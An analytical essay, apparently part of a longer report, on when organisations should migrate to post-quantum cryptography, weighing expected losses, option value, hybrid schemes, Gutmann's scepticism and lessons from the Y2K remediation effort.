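For a signing key, x depends on whether devices can switch to a new key, rather than on how long data must stay secret, because old signatures give an attacker nothing to decrypt. It is zero if devices can switch. Otherwise, it is the working life of the last device sold with the old key, which is 20 years in this example of a maker that takes three years to change its design.

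The survey results that Shaw used cover only ten and fifteen years, so most of the table is extrapolated. Its probabilities for short periods may be too high. The upper curve gives a 22% chance within five years, while the survey's upper five-year average in 2024 was 14%. A later forecast would change the result for the payment session most. *Quantum Horizon* gives the 2040s as the most probable date for the machine, which would make a payment sent today very safe. The medical record would still be at serious risk, because its 22-year period, starting now, ends in 2048.

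A single deadline for all data therefore makes little sense. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, calculates from the same survey series that the same deadline could leave data with a five-year life at about 18% risk of exposure and data with a 30-year life at 83%.

### From a probability to a decision

A high chance of exposure does not by itself justify spending money. Acting early is worthwhile if

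p × L > C

where L is the loss that early action would avoid, p is the chance that this loss would otherwise have occurred, and C is the added cost of acting early. For recorded data, p combines three chances: that somebody records the data, that a machine arrives while the data still matters, and that its owner chooses to spend machine time on it.

The following numbers are invented to show the method. "Acting early" means finishing in two years instead of seven.

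| Asset | Loss | Recorded or reachable | Machine in time | Attacker chooses it | Expected loss avoided | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry's cables | $500 million | 80% | 75% | 50% | $150 million | $20 million |
| Device maker's signing key | $1 billion | 100% | 20% | 5% | $10 million | $3 million |
| Hospital's records | $100 million | 20% | 75% | 1% | $150,000 | $50,000 for software, $2 million for equipment |
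| Online shop's payments | $5 million | 20% | 25% | 0.1% | $250 | close to zero |

Under Mosca's inequality, the hospital looks about as urgent as the ministry. But in this calculation, the hospital should install the software update and not replace working equipment early, at least not because of the quantum threat alone. The shop needs only the updates it would get anyway.

The hospital's result depends heavily on the 1% figure. Early machines will break few keys, but quantum computers might become common and cheap within the 30 years that a record stays sensitive. The hospital may also count only its own fines and lawsuits, while patients bear much of the harm. This is a good reason for governments to set deadlines instead of leaving the choice to each organisation.

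The chance that an attacker records an organization's traffic can also rise over time. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) estimates that storing 1% of the world's traffic would cost on the order of a billion dollars a year, even at commercial cloud prices. The opening messages of a connection show whether it uses post-quantum key establishment, so an attacker can discard the protected traffic and keep the rest. As other organizations switch, late adopters' traffic becomes a larger share of what is worth storing.

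Ordinary theft has the opposite effect, because a quantum computer adds no harm if hackers have already taken the data. Suppose hackers break into an archive once every five years on average. A secret that must last 15 years then has only a 5% chance of doing so, even without quantum computers. On Shaw's curve, the chance that a quantum computer exposes it first falls from 51–70% to about 11–21%. Early migration therefore helps most where other defences are already good.

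Shaw tested this reasoning on four public software systems, using assumed inputs. In a national identity system, the quantum threat raised the data packets sent from enrolment centres from sixth priority to first. In a banking system, it changed no rankings. In three of the four systems, the quantum threat changed the order less than a plausible disagreement between two analysts would. The arrival date accounted for only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the cost of the quantum threat to each system's key asset, while the value of the data and the share that was new each year accounted for 73–91%. These percentages depend on the ranges Shaw chose, but they suggest that many organisations would learn more from examining their own data than from another forecast of the arrival date.

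### The value of waiting

Waiting can have what economists call option value if an organisation may learn more and can still act on it. Waiting has this value for signatures because quantum forgery is impossible until a capable machine exists, though the owner must still leave enough time to migrate. Waiting loses much of this value for secrets that someone is already recording, as Simon Baradziej argues in a 2026 article that Shaw summarises.

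The main thing an agency can learn by waiting is whether the new standards will be broken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it plans to spend $10 million on encryption devices that can run only ML-KEM, and that there is a 20% chance of a break that forces it to replace them. The expected replacement cost is $2 million. If a tenth of the risk falls within the next two years, waiting that long avoids only $200,000 of that cost. It also saves about $800,000 in interest. The agency should buy now if two more years of exposed traffic would cost it more than about $1 million in expected losses.

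The record of past breaks suggests that waiting a few years before adopting a new scheme removes little of the risk. *GAUGE* lists 22 cryptographic schemes and hardness assumptions, of which ten had been broken by 2025, at ages from six to 22 years, with a median of about 12. Module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM, was 11 years old in that year and unbroken. Ten breaks are too few for a precise estimate, and the list mixes very different kinds of cryptography, but there is no sign that a scheme becomes safe after its first few years.

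Combining old and new methods reduces the harm from choosing badly, because the connection stays secure as long as either method holds. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE alongside X25519 in real browser connections. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the test traffic was still as safe as ordinary traffic. Cryptographers disagree about which half of today's usual hybrid, ML-KEM-768 or X25519, is weaker. According to daily.dev, Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda have bet a $5,000 charitable donation on which will break first by the end of 2040, with Green betting against ML-KEM-768, the lattice scheme.

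The case for hybrid signatures is weaker. In April, Valsorda (2026) argued in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* for going straight to ML-DSA. A draft standard for combined signatures had 18 types of key, and he thought working out how to handle them would waste time. After November's quantum algorithm for structured lattices, CIRG encouraged hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The second signature now looks worth the trouble for a device that will be hard to update for 20 years, but probably not for a web certificate that lasts weeks.

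Equipment that can accept new algorithms avoids much of the dilemma. If an updatable version of the agency's devices costs $1 million more, it is worth buying to avoid an expected $2 million replacement, whether the break comes from a quantum computer, a mathematician or an AI model. An inventory of cryptography is useful under almost every forecast, including one in which no CRQC is built. INFORMS (2026) points out that expired certificates already crash important services and that updates to cryptographic libraries break working systems. After the NSA's December warning, an organisation with a good inventory could quickly find where it used the elliptic curves in question. The main exceptions are small firms that rent nearly all their software, because their suppliers have to do this work.

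### Gutmann's objection

Peter Gutmann, a computer-security researcher at the University of Auckland, thinks that planning for quantum attacks distracts people from attacks that are already happening. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, he compares quantum codebreaking to Schwerer Gustav, a 1,350-ton German gun from the Second World War. Thousands of men and two anti-aircraft battalions supported the gun, which fired about 50 shells at Sevastopol. All 13 shells aimed at one fort missed, and a handful of aircraft could have done the same job as the gun.

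Gutmann's evidence about real threats comes from OWASP, a foundation whose list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications has changed little in twenty years. Attackers who exploit these flaws can often get all of a system's data, but he knows of no criminal who has used the famous attacks on cryptography presented at conferences. He also argues that academics, standards bodies, developers and journalists all benefit from excitement about quantum attacks, so nobody has a reason to stop it.

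New cryptography can also make systems less secure. The standards for TLS already fill nearly 2,000 pages, and each change adds code that may contain mistakes. Some of the safest systems Gutmann has audited support a single set of algorithms with no options. This is a serious argument against supporting many algorithms for the sake of agility. It is less persuasive against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which Valsorda considers much easier to implement safely than the methods they replace.

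Gutmann dismisses the harvesting of encrypted traffic for later decryption because trillions of web connections a year each have their own key, and most of what they carry will interest nobody in 30 years. He cites a German government study that estimated that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take 100 days and €4 million of electricity. These points count against mass decryption, but a spy agency needs to decrypt only the conversations it cares about. He also expects that breaking each key would require a newly built experiment that might take months to prepare. But a fault-tolerant quantum computer would be programmable, so its owner could attack a new key without rebuilding it.

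Several of Gutmann's critics accept part of his case. Rodney Van Meter, who researches quantum networks, agrees in *Bollocks* (2025) that companies have much larger security problems, but thinks it borders on irresponsible to assume that quantum computers will never arrive. Gutmann argues that quantum computers have factored nothing interesting, and Bernstein (2025) replies that the same reasoning 70 years ago would have ruled out landing on the Moon. On the mailing list where Gutmann first posted his slides, Farrell (2024) mostly agreed with him and wished people would relax about signatures, but thought hybrid key establishment was worth doing because the possible harm was so great. Hallam-Baker (2024) expected investors in quantum computers to lose their money, but put the chance of success at 1% or more.

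Valsorda thinks that nobody outside the field can responsibly put the chance of a machine by 2030 below 1%, and that this is reason enough to act. For him it probably is, since one change to a widely used library protects a huge number of people with little burden on each. But a 1% chance justifies action only if the loss is more than 100 times the added cost, and a company replacing factory controllers may not meet that test.

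Gutmann's rule that organisations should fix the top ten problems before looking at exotic ones goes too far in the other direction, because an organisation that waited for the ordinary problems to disappear would never replace any cryptography. In 2003 American researchers set four grand challenges in computer security, including the elimination of widespread viruses and spam within a decade. Twenty years later, many participants in a review said that none had been met.

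Ranking ordinary security fixes and post-quantum upgrades in a single list works better than finishing one kind of work before starting the other. In Shaw's model of a medical-record system, fixing all the ordinary problems first leads to losses of $40.0 million, and doing all the quantum work first leads to $36.8 million. Ranking every task by the cost of delaying it reduces the losses to $30.8 million. The figures assume one team and equally long tasks, but the principle fits Gutmann's best point. An unpatched server that criminals can enter today should usually come before a post-quantum upgrade. But if a diplomatic link has no other obvious weakness, its upgrade should not have to wait until every server is patched.

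In May, Gutmann (2026) added in *Two physics experiment questions* that AI models were already finding unknown flaws in people's software, whichever post-quantum algorithm they had chosen. Six months later, AI models had also found weaknesses in cryptography itself. These weaknesses add to his list of urgent software repairs, but they also make keeping cryptography replaceable part of the ordinary security work he wants people to do.

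### A priority for the long-term future?

Some philanthropists and researchers look for the problems whose solution would do most for future generations. They usually ask how much is at stake, whether extra work would help and how many people are already working on the problem. In *Assessing the impact of quantum cryptanalysis* (2020), Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2020 hardware forecast, concluded that quantum code-breaking should not be a priority for this group. Sevilla recommended little beyond supporting the existing post-quantum organisations and the experts who test their schemes.

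Sevilla's main reasons were that capable institutions were already working on the problem and that the damage would be limited even if they failed. Without any public-key cryptography, people could still use symmetric keys. Giving every pair among 1,000 people a separate key would take 499,500 keys. A trusted centre that shared one key with each person would need only 1,000, and could create a temporary key whenever two of them wanted to talk. Mobile networks already rely on secret keys stored in SIM cards. But the centre could read everyone's messages. As a last resort, he suggested that people could exchange keys physically, for example to keep online payments working.

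A reader objected that the fallback would not protect messages an adversary had already stored. Sevilla agreed, but did not think this changed the conclusion. That seems right for most data, since old leaks can ruin lives and expose spies but rarely affect civilisation as a whole. In *Forecasting quantum computing*, Sevilla (2021) expected large quantum computers to take more than a decade to arrive and post-quantum cryptography to be in wide use by then. Five years later, adoption of post-quantum cryptography is well under way for key establishment but not for signatures.

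The argument for a higher priority concerns conflict between great powers. A state that secretly read or forged its rival's military messages might gain a lasting advantage, or frighten the rival into a rash attack. If there were a 1% chance that a state secretly gained this ability, and a 1% chance that this then caused a nuclear war, the combined risk would be one in 10,000. Both 1% figures are guesses, but a risk of that size could outweigh all the financial losses from broken encryption.

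However, extra money spent on a large risk is not always well spent. Governments have far more access to their own command systems than any charity does, and strong reasons to protect them. The neglected work is narrower and includes helping poorer states migrate, studying alternatives to lattice-based cryptography, and encouraging nuclear powers to check how their warning systems receive keys. Sevilla's overall conclusion still looks sound, although the work with nuclear powers may deserve more attention than its small budget suggests.

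### Lessons for other new capabilities

Few threats come with as much warning as the one quantum computers pose to cryptography. For most of the 30 years between Shor's algorithm and the first standard replacements for the cryptography it breaks, organisations had little reason to hurry because the date was distant and uncertain, and good alternatives took a long time to develop. The long warning helped mainly because a small group of researchers used the time to invent and test defences before most users wanted them.

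Other technologies can also cause harm, or do good, retroactively. In 2018 Californian police identified the Golden State Killer by comparing DNA from crimes committed decades earlier with a genealogy database. The offender could not have known in the 1970s what a stored sample would later reveal. Anyone who releases or transmits sensitive data is similarly unable to know what future methods will reveal. People can best limit such harm when they create the record, so an expected method can justify precautions before it works.

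Early action is much easier to justify when a defence is known. People worried about quantum attacks can install tested software, but they may not know what would help against a vaguely described future technology. The lesson therefore applies only to some alarming forecasts, and best to those where the danger has a clear mechanism, the precaution is cheap and delay makes some of the harm irreversible.

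### The year 2000 problem

The closest comparison for the scale of the work is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A person born in 1965 would be 35 in 2000, but a program subtracting 65 from 00 would get −65. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing such code. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion in the United States alone.

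Y2K caused few serious failures, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had little trouble. But those countries often used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. Systems that had not been repaired did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer calculated mothers' ages wrongly and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A faulty repair also interrupted the processing of data from American spy satellites for several days.

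The best way to tell successful prevention from a false alarm is to look at systems that nobody repaired, but even this evidence is mixed for Y2K. Much of the spending on critical systems was probably justified, while some of the spending on systems that could have been fixed after they failed was probably wasted.

*Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can’t Wait* (Weldon, 2025) reports a comparison of the quantum threat to Y2K "but with far more severe consequences". That is plausible for secrets and forged updates, though the quantum threat would not strike every system on the same day. The more important difference is that quantum computers could expose messages sent years before the repair (Deeplinks, *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early*, 2026). Y2K also had a fixed date and failures that users could see.

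Judging the quantum migration afterwards will be even harder. If no CRQC exists by 2045, critics will call the work a waste, even though a good precaution against a 30% risk proves unnecessary seven times out of ten. If a CRQC does exist, its owner may never reveal which messages it has read. Old bitcoin with visible public keys could serve as a rough test because a thief with a CRQC would want to take them, though an intelligence agency would probably leave them alone.
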